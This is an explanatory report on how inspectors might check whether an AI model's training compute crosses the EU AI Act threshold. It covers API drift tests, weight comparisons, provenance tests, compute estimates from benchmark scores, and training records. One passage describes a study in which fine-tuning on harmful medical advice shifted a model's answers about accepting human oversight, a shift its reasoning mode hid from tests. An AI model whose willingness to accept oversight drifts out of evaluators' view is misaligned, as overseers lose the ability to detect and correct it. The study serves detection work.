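Gao and colleagues tested their method on models they had modified themselves. With 10 answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden statistical mark in their output. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, the test flagged it more than half the time after 42 weight updates. The test worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, which suggests that the effects of training are hard to confine to one subject.

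In the summer of 2024, they then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each audit. Meta had published the weights, so every company should have been offering the same models, but 11 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights.

Some of the differences were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original's about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the original's, which a change of settings might explain. A large difference between two batches of answers therefore doesn't imply that a model was trained a lot further, or at all.

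### More sensitive tests

Later work made these tests cheaper and more sensitive. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some companies return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the token will usually still appear, but the change will be visible in its log probability.

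Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and requested one token. The log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in groups of varying size, so the researchers averaged each token's log probability over several requests. They then calculated how far the averages had moved and used the same kind of shuffling test.

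To measure sensitivity, they made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to the weights or deleting some of them. Their method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. Checking a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

This sensitivity both helps and hinders checks against a threshold, because a single training step and a much longer run would both set off the alarm. If the conversation is 1,000 tokens long and the model has 8 billion parameters, one step takes about 5×10^13 FLOP. The reinforcement learning in the running example takes 2.2×10^24 FLOP, about 46 billion times as much.

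Chauvin and colleagues also watched 189 real endpoints for more than four months. Since frequent checks produce many false alarms at ordinary significance levels, they flagged a change only when the measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

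Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. A second method needs only the model's text output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. At that setting a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one of the two and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

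They used five such prompts where possible and collected three answers a day to each. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 endpoints and found 8 lasting changes. Only one had a confirmed cause, and it was a replacement, not further training. The hosting company Together AI had publicly announced that it was redirecting requests for a model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different one with 14 billion.

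### What else changes the answers

Replacement is one of at least five causes that can produce the same alarm as training.

| Cause | What the company changes | Evidence that it affects answers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The hidden instructions that precede each conversation | xAI's Grok behaved differently on X after three such changes in 2025 |
| Sampling settings | How the service picks tokens, including the temperature | An audit flagged 60% of cases in which only the temperature had changed, to zero |
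| Compression | The precision of the weights, which it rounds to save memory | Gao and colleagues' test detected several kinds |
| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the model | Bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks |
| Routing | Which model answers the request | Together AI's redirected model |

None of these adds to a model's training compute. The examples of Grok and Claude come from Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper. The temperature result comes from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which measured how often one audit confuses a change of settings with a change of model. The audit flagged 78% of cases in which a different model was answering. It flagged only 8% of cases in which the temperature had changed slightly, but 61% of those in which the service had switched between the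 lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort, an ordinary setting that determines how long a model works before it answers.

Serving software can change a model's answers even when a company changes nothing on purpose. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open models on their own machines and through commercial services, using settings that should remove all randomness. Across 100 questions, the services' answers never exactly matched the local ones. The researchers regard log probabilities as the strongest evidence available from software alone, but these also varied slightly between types of chip and versions of the serving software.

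An inspector can allow for such differences, but will then miss more real changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set the alarm threshold high enough to pass a model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. It then applied the same standard to older tests, including Gao and colleagues' test and one, also described in *DiFR* (2025), that ranks an endpoint's answer among about 100 answers from a private copy of the model. With 200 requests, neither of these two could detect that a cheaper model was writing a tenth of the answers.

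TokenRhythm's own test did better. It uses a private copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. It detected the cheaper model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each honest endpoint in the main study at most 7% of the time.

In all three weak results, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, which has the same number of parameters. In one of these settings, the test never detected the substitute when it wrote a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter. This pairing is the one in the study that most resembles a model and its further-trained successor. A company that had switched fully to a new version would be easier to catch, because every answer would come from the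 new version.

### Training that the test misses

A drift check can also miss extensive further training. The simplest reason is that the developer hasn't released the new version yet. The model in the running example crosses 10^25 FLOP before its reinforcement learning is finished. If the developer updates its service only when training ends, customers are still using the old weights when the model crosses the threshold. Even a perfect drift check would then find nothing, although the duty to notify has already begun.

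Training can also change the weights in use without changing the answers to the test prompts. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer whether it assigns the leading token a probability of 99% or 70%. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes to the weights become impossible to detect on prompts with one clear leading token and extremely easy to detect on prompts where tokens tie for the lead. Most prompts an inspector might think of, such as factual questions, probably have a clear leading token.

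Reasoning can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. (This Kaplan is a Stanford lecturer, not the Anthropic scientist mentioned earlier.) He then asked the models about matters such as accepting human oversight, wording each question six ways. The answers of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful.

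When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share of the training data rose. Measurements of the model's internal state had already shown this shift, but an inspector who tested the model only with its normal settings would have missed it. Training on harmful advice also shifted the model far more than training on correct advice, although a token of either takes the same compute.

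To make drift checks more informative, Kaplan suggests comparing two batches from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise. By his account, Chen and colleagues found that a single version of the OpenAI models gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they repeated a question. This provides a baseline for their finding that 67.6% of GPT-4's answers on the counting task changed between March and June. Kaplan also suggests that testers who find no change report how large a change the test could have missed.

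### Comparing the weights themselves

Suppose the inspector has the weights from before and after. Comparing them rules out most of the other explanations, because a system prompt, a temperature setting or a bug in the serving software doesn't change the weights. If the two files are identical, no training has changed the model.

If they differ, the inspector can first count the parameters. The model in the running example has 100 billion, so each training token takes 6×10^11 FLOP. At that rate, the developer would need about 2.7 trillion tokens of ordinary training to get from the release total to the threshold. But the weights contain no record of how many tokens the developer used.

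The inspector can also test whether one model descends from another. Developers start pre-training from random weights, so two models trained separately should be no more similar than chance allows. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test correctly identified every pair with a shared origin among all 210 pairs of 21 open models. It still worked when one of the models had been extensively fine-tuned.

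A rougher version of the test needs only the models' answers to prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model agrees with its suspected parent on random prompts more often than unrelated models do. This relies on fine-tuning making only modest changes to the model, which may not be true when the later training takes several times as much compute as the original.

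Tests of whether one model descends from another have a direct legal use in the EU, because the compute used to train a model's starting weights counts toward that model's total. If Cursor had not confirmed that Composer descends from Kimi K2.5, such a test could have shown that Composer's total was at least as large as Kimi's, though putting a number on that minimum would still require knowing Kimi's total.

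Finally, the inspector can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see how large the changes are and where they lie, which gives some idea of the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models and seven training methods, and found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, scattered across nearly all parts of the model. Fine-tuning on worked examples leaves only about 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025). If most but not all of the weights are unchanged, reinforcement learning is therefore a reasonable guess.

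The same figures show why the share of a model's weights that changed is a poor guide to how much compute the further training used. An ordinary fine-tune of 4.2×10^20 FLOP could change most of the weights, while reinforcement learning using 5,000 times as much compute might change a tenth of them.

Measuring how far the weights move works no better. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) did this for a model with half a billion parameters, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights.

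| Fine-tuning steps | Distance moved, full fine-tuning | Distance moved, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3×10^-5 | 4.3×10^-9 |
| 16 | 1.3×10^-4 | 9.5×10^-8 |
| 256 | 3.5×10^-3 | 1.4×10^-5 |

After 256 steps of LoRA, the weights had moved about as far as after a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA skips some of the calculations, but 256 steps would still take well over a hundred times the compute of one full step. The distance also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step shifts the weights. In a short run, halving the learning rate roughly halves the movement without changing the compute. In a long run, later steps can undo earlier ones, so the distance from start to end may be much shorter than the path the weights took.

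### Why the weights don't give the FLOP

A large change in a model's weights can take very little compute. For example, a developer can merge two models with the same structure by averaging their weights, which takes one addition and one multiplication per parameter. For models with 100 billion parameters, that is 2×10^11 operations, or a third of what it takes to train one of them on a single token. The merged model can differ from the original in nearly every weight.

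This case is even harder to check because the law also counts the compute used to train the merged weights. A merge that takes almost no compute can therefore add 10^24 FLOP or more to the legal total. To work out the added amount from the weights, the inspector would have to identify the other model and learn how much compute its developer had used.

There is no maximum either, because a developer can spend any amount of compute on work that doesn't affect the weights. The discarded attempts in the running example took 6×10^23 FLOP to generate, enough to take the model over the threshold. The final weights would be identical if the developer had never generated those attempts and had trained on the same remaining ones.

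An inspector could check parts of the training run by repeating them, using the training data and weights saved at intervals during the run. But two sets of weights alone could result from widely different amounts of training compute.

### What an inspector can conclude

A positive drift check indicates, with a stated risk of false alarm, that the service now answers the test prompts differently. This is a good reason to ask the company what it changed, but it is weak evidence of further training and no evidence that the model has crossed a threshold. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an inspector monitoring 1,000 similar endpoints would have to investigate about 860 alarms a year. Very few of these could be threshold crossings, because a model must start close to the threshold or receive an enormous amount of further training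 to cross it.

A negative result means that the version in use, with the settings tested, has not changed by more than the test can detect on those prompts. A comparison of a few dozen written answers would miss many changes. If the test compares log probabilities, a negative result makes it likely that the same weights are still in use, since 2.2×10^24 FLOP of training should change them much more than one step of fine-tuning does. This is an extrapolation, because the altered models in that study had at most 8 billion parameters and none had been through reinforcement learning as part of the experiment.

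If the inspector already knows that the model took 8.4×10^24 FLOP to train, a convincing finding of no further training means that this figure still holds for the version in use. The inspector needs other sources for the figure itself and for any information about a newer version that the developer is still training.

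## Can capability evaluations show how much compute a model has used?

An inspector can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, usually with an uncertainty of a factor of three or more. Such estimates can expose many companies that report a tenth of the compute they used, and nearly all that report a hundredth, but they are too imprecise to detect an increase as small as the 26% in the running example, which takes the model over the EU threshold.

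### From compute to scores and back

A language model's predictions improve smoothly as its developer spends more compute on pre-training. Researchers measure the improvement by the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They fit a formula called a scaling law to the results of many training runs. One common form is:

loss = a / compute^g + floor

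Here a and g are constants that depend on how the developer trains its models, and the floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Models with a lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so more compute usually means higher scores.

Erben and colleagues propose using this relationship in reverse, to estimate compute from scores. A regulator could use it to spot-check models that are supposedly well below the threshold, and to find models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The regulator would only need to question the model, without seeing the developer's code, data or accounts, and could test a model whose developer had never reported anything.

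Erben and colleagues cite Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) as evidence that compute can predict a model's overall performance across many tasks, but not its performance on each individual task.

Some of the best support for the idea comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and concluded that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance differences among the most capable ones. Their formula, slightly simplified, is:

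log-odds of score = 0.79 × log10(compute) + efficiency

The score is the share of questions the model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after a correction for guessing. Its log-odds is the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. The efficiency term covers everything else that affects the score, such as the quality of the training data. Solving for compute gives:

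log10(compute) = (log-odds of score − efficiency) / 0.79

Suppose two equally efficient models score 40% and 60%. Their log-odds are −0.41 and 0.41, a difference of 0.81. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.03 orders of magnitude, so the second model used about 11 times as much compute as the first.

The formula works best in the middle of the scale. A rise from 50% to 51% implies a 12% increase in compute, but a rise from 98% to 99% implies an almost eightfold increase. An inspector therefore needs tests hard enough that the model gets many questions wrong.

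Combining several benchmarks helps with this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + efficiency

Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. Solving for compute gives compute = exp((capability − efficiency) / k).

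Both ways of inferring compute from capability require the inspector to know the model's efficiency, which is difficult because efficiency differs between model families. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined the benchmark scores of 77 open models into a few measures of capability. Within a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, the main measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and this relationship accounted for more than 90% of the variation. But each family had its own line, and compute alone predicted performance poorly across families.

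Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. This is sensible for comparing abilities, but it doesn't give the compute that the developer used. An inspector who learned that a model performs like a Llama 2 trained with 10^25 FLOP would still have to work out how much more efficiently the model was trained than Llama 2.

### How analysts estimate undisclosed totals

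The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, faces this problem whenever a company doesn't disclose its compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes its analysts' methods. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they count the operations, as in the first rule of thumb. If they know which chips the developer used and for how long, they can calculate the total from the chips' speed and an assumed utilisation. If they know too little for either method, they can estimate compute from benchmark scores.

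To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores, researchers collect models with known compute and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. They find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score and read off the compute. They then check whether the estimates remain reasonable when they leave out some of the results, and combine the estimates with anything they know about the developer's chips. For the leading models of 2024, they used only reference models at least about as efficient as Llama 3.

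For a study of Chinese AI, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 11 models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It called these figures more speculative than most of its other estimates and left them out of its main dataset.

Epoch AI also grades the estimates in its database. It expects 90% of its "confident" figures to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, 90% of its "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and 90% of its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. The GPT-4 estimate is graded "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the model's chips and training time. So even a "confident" figure could easily be wrong by more than the 26% in the running example.

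### How much efficiency varies

Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into performance 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 41-fold gap corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of about 4.

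This is consistent with the finding that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, because the two top models compared, from the beginning and end of the period, differed in compute by a factor of nearly 5,000. A fourfold difference in efficiency is small next to that, but it far outweighs a 26% difference in compute.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about twice as efficiently. An inspector who knows a model's developer could correct for these averages, but the 41-fold gap would remain because it reflects differences between models from the same company.

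The choice of test also affects the compute estimate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the institute's overall capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. An inspector using only programming tests would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known benchmarks without much improving its other abilities, which would lead the inspector to overestimate its compute.

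The errors are probably larger for the kind of model in the running example. Mertens and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because they lacked the data to compare them fairly. Very few compute figures for reinforcement learning are public, so outside analysts can't fit good curves for it. The European Commission may eventually be able to do better, since providers above the threshold must report their totals to it.

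### How fast efficiency changes

Efficiency also improves over time as developers find better algorithms and data, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. If the inspector's reference models are a year older than the model under test, the inspector will overestimate its training compute unless they correct for a year of progress, and the right correction is very uncertain.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and reports that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues put the annual reduction at about sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts it at about tenfold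 once all training is included. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these figures.

The last column below shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall by a factor of 1.26 at each rate, which is the same factor as the increase in the running example.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Time to fall by a factor of 1.26 |
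|---|---|---|---|
| Study of 231 models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 86 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 47 days |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 37 days |
| MIRI | 60-fold | | 21 days |

If a developer started about five weeks later with up-to-date methods, then at Epoch AI's rate its new model could match the further-trained model in the example with no more than 8.4×10^24 FLOP, the compute used before the further training. Evaluators could not tell the two models apart by their test scores.

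The inspector could correct for the average rate, but the range of plausible rates matters more. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that the yearly factor is between 2 and 50. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, that is a standard error of about 0.55 for each year between the reference models and the model under test. The author, Anson Ho, warns that the figures rest on little data and doubtful assumptions. For example, one of his earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

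A single correction may also be wrong for models of different sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. In an example from the paper cited by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. The paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, ten million times below the EU threshold, so a correction for large models has to be extrapolated.

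### Could a test detect the crossing?

The reinforcement learning in the running example multiplies the model's compute by 1.26, which adds 0.10 to its base-10 logarithm. Suppose the inspector's estimates have a standard error of 0.5 on this scale, so that about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. This figure is illustrative and rather optimistic, since Mertens and colleagues found a spread of 0.63, and references one year out of date would alone add an error of about 0.55.

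The developer has declared 8.4×10^24 FLOP. The inspector estimates the compute from test scores and raises an alarm if the estimate is too far above the declared figure. To accuse an honest developer only 5% of the time, the inspector has to set the alarm 1.645 standard errors above it:

1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82, a factor of 6.6

The alarm therefore goes off only if the estimate is above 5.6×10^25 FLOP.

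The reinforcement learning raises the true total by 0.10, or one-fifth of a standard error. The estimate now has to be 1.44 standard errors too high to set off the alarm, instead of 1.645. The chance of this is about 7%, so the inspector would miss about 93% of such crossings, compared with 95% if they ignored the scores and picked 5% of models at random.

To catch 80% of crossings like this one, the inspector would need a standard error of about 0.04, which means most estimates would have to be within 10% of the true value.

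Comparing the estimate directly with the threshold doesn't help either. If the estimate happened to be exactly right, an inspector with no other information would put the chance that the model was above 10^25 FLOP at 44% before the extra training and 52% after it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An inspector who tested the model at release has a better option, which is to compare the new version with the old one. Both come from the same developer and the same pre-training, so much of the uncertainty about efficiency should cancel out. If the efficiency term stays the same, the formula becomes:

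log10(compute after / compute before) = gain in log-odds / 0.79

A 26% increase in compute should then raise the log-odds by 0.08, enough to raise a score from 50% to 52%. With about 7,700 questions for each version, the inspector would detect a two-point gain 80% of the time. Fewer would be needed if both versions answered the same questions.

However, the efficiency term varies. The formula comes mostly from differences in pre-training, and other kinds of training can improve a model far more for the same number of operations. The same gain in score can therefore require different amounts of compute.

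OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows how large the error can be. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably used as its starting point. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. According to the essay, using the same amount of compute for further pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

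On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1 has 2.28. Their formula would turn this gain into compute as follows:

exp((2.28 − 1.77) / 0.168) ≈ 21

An inspector who relied on capability evaluations would conclude that OpenAI had increased the model's training compute 21-fold, when the real increase was probably less than 10%. Some of the capability gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering, which takes no training compute.

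The compute needed for a given improvement varies even among reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. That fraction is close to the one in the running example, but nobody could have worked it out from the 61-point gain alone.

An inspector would need the developer's records to learn from its previous training runs how much compute it uses to reach a given test score. If those records also covered the run in question, the inspector would not need the test scores.

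### Large gains with little training compute

To compare such improvements, analysts use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pre-training compute to get the same result. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts this gain at roughly 10 for early reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks. A developer that applied the same methods to a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP could make it perform like an older-style model above the EU threshold, with little additional compute.

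Some capability gains require no further training. OpenAI's o3 scored considerably higher with tools than without them, although the weights were the same. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to external tools. If an inspector tested a model without tools in January and with them in June, it would look as though the developer had trained the model further.

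The length of the model's reasoning has a similar effect. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a developer might get the capability of a 10^26 FLOP model from one trained with only 10^24 FLOP by letting it reason for longer and try each problem repeatedly. The example is only illustrative, but it shows why the inspector has to fix the amount of computation allowed for each answer. Ho and colleagues also caution that benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the tools around the model and the compute it may use while answering.

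Distillation also makes it hard to infer compute from capabilities, because a small model trained to imitate a large one gets some of the benefit of the large model's training, which the EU doesn't count toward the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, retained 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. An inspector who assumed that both models needed the same compute to reach a given level of capability would overestimate DistilBERT's compute roughly 30-fold.

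A score that is high for the reported compute could therefore mean that the company under-reported, or that it distilled a larger model and reported correctly. Distillation is common enough for this to matter. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated how capability relates to compute, but an inspector can't exclude a model merely because it may be distilled.

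### Large amounts of compute with little gain

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its time, in early 2025. It had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the data of Mertens and colleagues, but they found that it was inefficient for an OpenAI model. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it has a capability of 2.09, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a much smaller reasoning model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

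Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model. Its capability score is 2.65, from which the formula of Ho and colleagues would imply that it took 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. The highest and lowest values of k from the three Llama families would give 16 and 106 times. All three figures contradict Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less compute.

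Some of the best models of 2026 may have taken less than a fortieth of the training compute of GPT-4.5, a weaker model from the year before. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues use a very uncertain outside estimate of about 4×10^27 FLOP.

GPT-4.5 isn't the only such case. A reader's reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong argues that the essay's high estimate depends largely on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that Meta and xAI made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. If so, later models could match theirs with much less, and progress would seem faster than it was. For an inspector, it matters more that a model with a mediocre score may still be above the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

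Further training can lower a score, as may have happened with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Scores can also understate a model's capabilities, which makes the compute estimate too low.

### What scores can catch

Test scores are more useful when a company has reported far less compute than it used. The table shows how often the test described above, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect different degrees of under-reporting. The middle column uses the illustrative standard error of 0.5. The columns on either side use 0.3, about as good as Epoch AI's "confident" estimates, and the 0.63 derived from Mertens and colleagues.

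| Actual compute compared with reported | Caught, error 0.3 | Caught, error 0.5 | Caught, error 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times (the running example) | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 48% | 24% | 19% |
| 10 times | 95% | 64% | 48% |
| 30 times | more than 99% | 90% | 76% |
| 100 times | more than 99% | 99% | 94% |

A regulator would have a fair chance of catching a company that reported only a tenth of its compute, and would very probably catch one that reported only a hundredth. Erben and colleagues use a similar margin for a related check. They suggest that if a provider calculates its compute in two ways and the results differ more than tenfold, the regulator should treat the discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance.

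The test can also identify unreported models. If an inspector estimates a model's compute at 10^26 FLOP with a standard error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and has no other information, there is about a 98% chance that the true figure is above 10^25. This assumes that the inspector has corrected for recent progress and used suitable reference models. Otherwise, a new and efficient model could get the same estimate even if its training compute was well below the threshold.

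Even when the discrepancy is large, a regulator should treat a flag only as a reason to ask questions. A regulator that tested 200 honestly reported models would flag about 10 of them, mostly those whose developers had used the least compute to reach a given capability. According to figures from Mertens and colleagues, about one honestly reported model in ten would appear to have used more than six times its reported compute. The developer may have distilled a larger model or found a better training method, and the regulator would have to ask for the training records to find out.

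## What do training records show about the total?

Training records can show how much compute a company added to a model, when it did so, who did the work and which earlier model they started from. Tests on the weights can sometimes identify the earlier model, but outsiders can't reliably determine the rest. Even good records don't give an exact total, because they contain hours and tokens that have to be converted into operations. The conversion rarely matters for a model far from a threshold, but the model in the running example ends up only 6% above the EU threshold, so the conversion can decide whether it is counted as over.

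### What a training run leaves behind

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Developers divide the chips among jobs with a program called a scheduler, which logs when each job started and stopped, how many chips it had and whose account it ran under. Multiplying chips by hours gives the job's chip-hours. The log doesn't record what the job was doing, so an inspector also needs other records.

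The training program reads a configuration file, which lists the model's size, the training settings and the starting weights. As it runs, it counts tokens and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which it can resume after a failure. Unlike a released weights file, a checkpoint normally includes the number of training steps so far. If each step of the reinforcement learning in the running example uses 20 million tokens, a step count of 100,000 implies a total of 2 trillion tokens.

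A series of checkpoints also documents the model's lineage. The developer can compute a hash of each checkpoint file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If the hash of the starting weights matches the hash of a published model's file, training began from exactly that file.

The last column of the table shows which records providers must include in their technical documentation under Annex XI of the AI Act.

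| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open | In Annex XI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Dates, chips and account for each job | What the job did | No |
| Chip-hours | How much chip time the training took | How fast the chips worked | Only as training time |
| Utilisation | The share of peak speed the chips reached | Which work counts toward the total | No |
| Token counts | How much data the model trained on | Attempts that the developer discarded | Yes, as the number of data points |
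| Model configuration | Parameters, settings, starting weights | How long the training ran | Architecture and number of parameters |
| Checkpoints and their lineage | The order of versions and the steps between them | Work that didn't change the weights | No |
| Logs of generated samples | All attempts, including discarded ones | Later training on those attempts | No |
| Invoices | Who paid for how much chip time, and when | Which model the chips worked on | No |
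| Energy use | Roughly how much the chips ran | Whether they were training or answering users | Yes, known or estimated |

Cloud companies hold some of this information too. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), these companies know the hardware and duration of each job because customers have to reserve the chips. They also monitor energy use and network traffic, and some record utilisation. They identify customers from billing and access data, but don't collect customers' code, training data or settings. Their records can therefore show who rented the chips and when, but not which model the customer trained.

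The legal duties also depend on who trained the model and for whom. A contract or invoice can show whether a company trained the model for itself or as the provider's contractor.

### What providers have to write down

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Annex XI requires figures for parameters, data, compute, training time and energy. It also requires "other relevant details related to the training", which might cover utilisation, but it doesn't list the logs and checkpoints that would support the figures. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to describe fine-tuning specifically.

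The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily, includes a standard *Model Documentation Form* for this information. The form calls for training compute to at least two significant figures and chip time to at least one. Rounded to one figure, anything from 250,000 to 350,000 chip-days becomes 3×10^5. Near the threshold, even two figures can be too few, since a total of 1.04×10^25 FLOP becomes 1.0×10^25 and no longer appears to exceed it.

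The form also has a single field for total compute, with no breakdown by stage. To find how much the developer in the running example had added, an inspector would have to subtract the total on the earlier version of the form, 8.4×10^24, from the total on the later one, 1.1×10^25. The result would be 2.6×10^24, although the developer really added 2.2×10^24. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers separately record the chips they used in each training phase, which would avoid this problem.

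The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have prepared the necessary documentation by now.

The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from this documentation, unless they are in the systemic-risk class. If the developer in the running example had released its weights under such a licence, it would not have to document the model's compute until the total passed 10^25 FLOP, but it would need to know the total to notice that it had passed the threshold. The European Commission expects all providers to track their compute, but its guidelines on this aren't binding.

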